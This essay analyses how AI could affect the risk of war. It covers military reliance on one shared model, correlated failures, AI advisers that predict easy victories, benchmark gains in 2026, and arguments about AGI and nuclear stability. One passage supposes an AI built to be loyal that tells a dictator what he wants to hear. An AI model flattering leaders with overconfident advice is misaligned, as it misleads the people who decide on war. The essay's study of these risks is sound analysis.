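By May 2025 more than 20,000 American military personnel were using Maven, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic, the maker of the Claude model inside Maven, from government systems. It gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's products. Commanders depended so heavily on Maven that they kept using it in the war.

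When many users depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose 100 headquarters use software that has a 5% chance of failing on the first day of a war. If the failures are independent, about five headquarters will lose their software, and almost certainly no more than 15. If all 100 rely on one model with one hidden flaw, there is a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of failures is five in both cases, so a planner who looks only at averages will miss the risk of losing all 100 at once.

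One language model may serve intelligence, targeting and supply, so a single flaw could affect all three at once. Earlier shared faults were narrower. Every American submarine that carried the Mark 14 torpedo had the same problems, but the army's guns were unaffected. If leaders understand this difference, the possibility of a sudden collapse should make them cautious, much as Fearon thinks all-or-nothing wars did in the nineteenth century. If the enemy knows about a flaw and they don't, it has a reason to attack. Buying from several companies reduces the risk, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. With a common model, however, one repair can reach every user.

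### AI as an adviser on war

Unlike the guns of 1914, an AI system might help to write the assessment of the chances of success that persuades a leader to go to war, even if nobody knows how reliable the system's judgement is. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider fears that leaders with little military experience will put too much confidence in AI assessments that predict an easy victory.

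Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, bases part of this argument on a game about a cyber weapon. Her players were on the brink of nuclear war and had no good way out. She gave them a new means of attacking the enemy's nuclear command system, with a warning that its effects and duration were uncertain. Hoping to escape, players discounted the uncertainty and used the weapon. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were more likely to use it and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The game shows how desperate people can persuade themselves that a new weapon will work, although it did not test AI advice.

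Schneider also argues that many AI products present their advice with too much confidence. A dictator who distrusts his generals might prefer an AI designed to be loyal, which would probably tell him what he wanted to hear. Human advisers do this too, as Russia's intelligence agencies did before 2022. But an AI has no career to protect, and a careful leader could ask it to argue against his plan. Kahn and colleagues think their results suggest that armed forces can reduce the miscalculation people expect from decision-support systems. Schneider also warns that officers who trust none of the machine's advice may be unable to act.

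Having several advisers helps less if they all consult the same AI model. Suppose a general staff and an intelligence agency each have a 20% chance of wrongly predicting a quick victory. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a leader who waits for them to agree has some protection. If both repeat the answer of one model with the same 20% error rate, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will still look like confirmation.

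### Expecting too little of AI

People have also underestimated AI, and its test scores rose very fast in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that no leading model scored above 0.5%. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September.

The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range.

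Some forecasters made the opposite mistake. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage predicted that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours.

A government that underestimates an enemy's AI may leave itself exposed, as Israel did with Egypt's missiles in 1973, but one that underestimates its own AI is less likely to start a war because of it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. They think this dismissal may make governments less likely to go to war to stop a rival's programme, but also more likely to neglect the risk of losing control of such a system.

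Rapidly rising scores are not evidence of success in battle, though they could easily have made an official who was too sceptical in March too confident by September. In an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, nobody cuts the power, supplies false information or changes the rules because the player is winning. Scores also depend on how people set up and use the model, which resembles Biddle's argument about force employment. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with other supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI.

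### What could a gamble on AI win?

Hitler could hope to conquer the Soviet Union in 1941, but nobody can safely try to conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, is unlikely to change this. An attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons first or stop almost every one launched. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. The plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

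If a plan has 1,000 essential steps and each independently works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works only 37% of the time. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the plan works 90% of the time. A leader would need to know which success rate was right, but just ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A real plan could include some backups, but the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or hide bombs on the seabed.

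Fearon thinks nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. He therefore sees less reason for a government to take extreme measures if a rival might develop AGI first. His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine and Iran. He also accepts that better targeting could help an attacker seize territory in some places, for example if China used it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He is more worried that AGI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons.

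Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems. Fearon's case against a planned first strike is still strong, because a leader could not test such a weapon against an enemy's entire nuclear force. But in a crisis, a false belief could be enough to cause a war. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly fears its nuclear weapons will soon be useless may feel it has to strike first. Fearon also considers mutual fear in a crisis more dangerous than a planned attack.

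Kreps thinks faster progress could reduce this fear by shortening what she considers the most dangerous time, the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once it arrives, AGI might help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a threat or a blockade.

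Her argument requires rivals to see enough of each other's progress, for example through published test results or estimates of computing power. She admits that a country which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Brundage objects that a race encourages companies to neglect safety. Two years before he wrote, companies often held back finished models for many months, but by the time he wrote, outside testers commonly had only days or weeks to test them. The volume's editors suggest that the same pressure could make companies and governments less open.

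The events of 2026 give Kreps only limited support. Foreign governments could see from public test scores that American models were improving very quickly. But METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably, and a rival could learn little from the scores about how an army using those models would fight.
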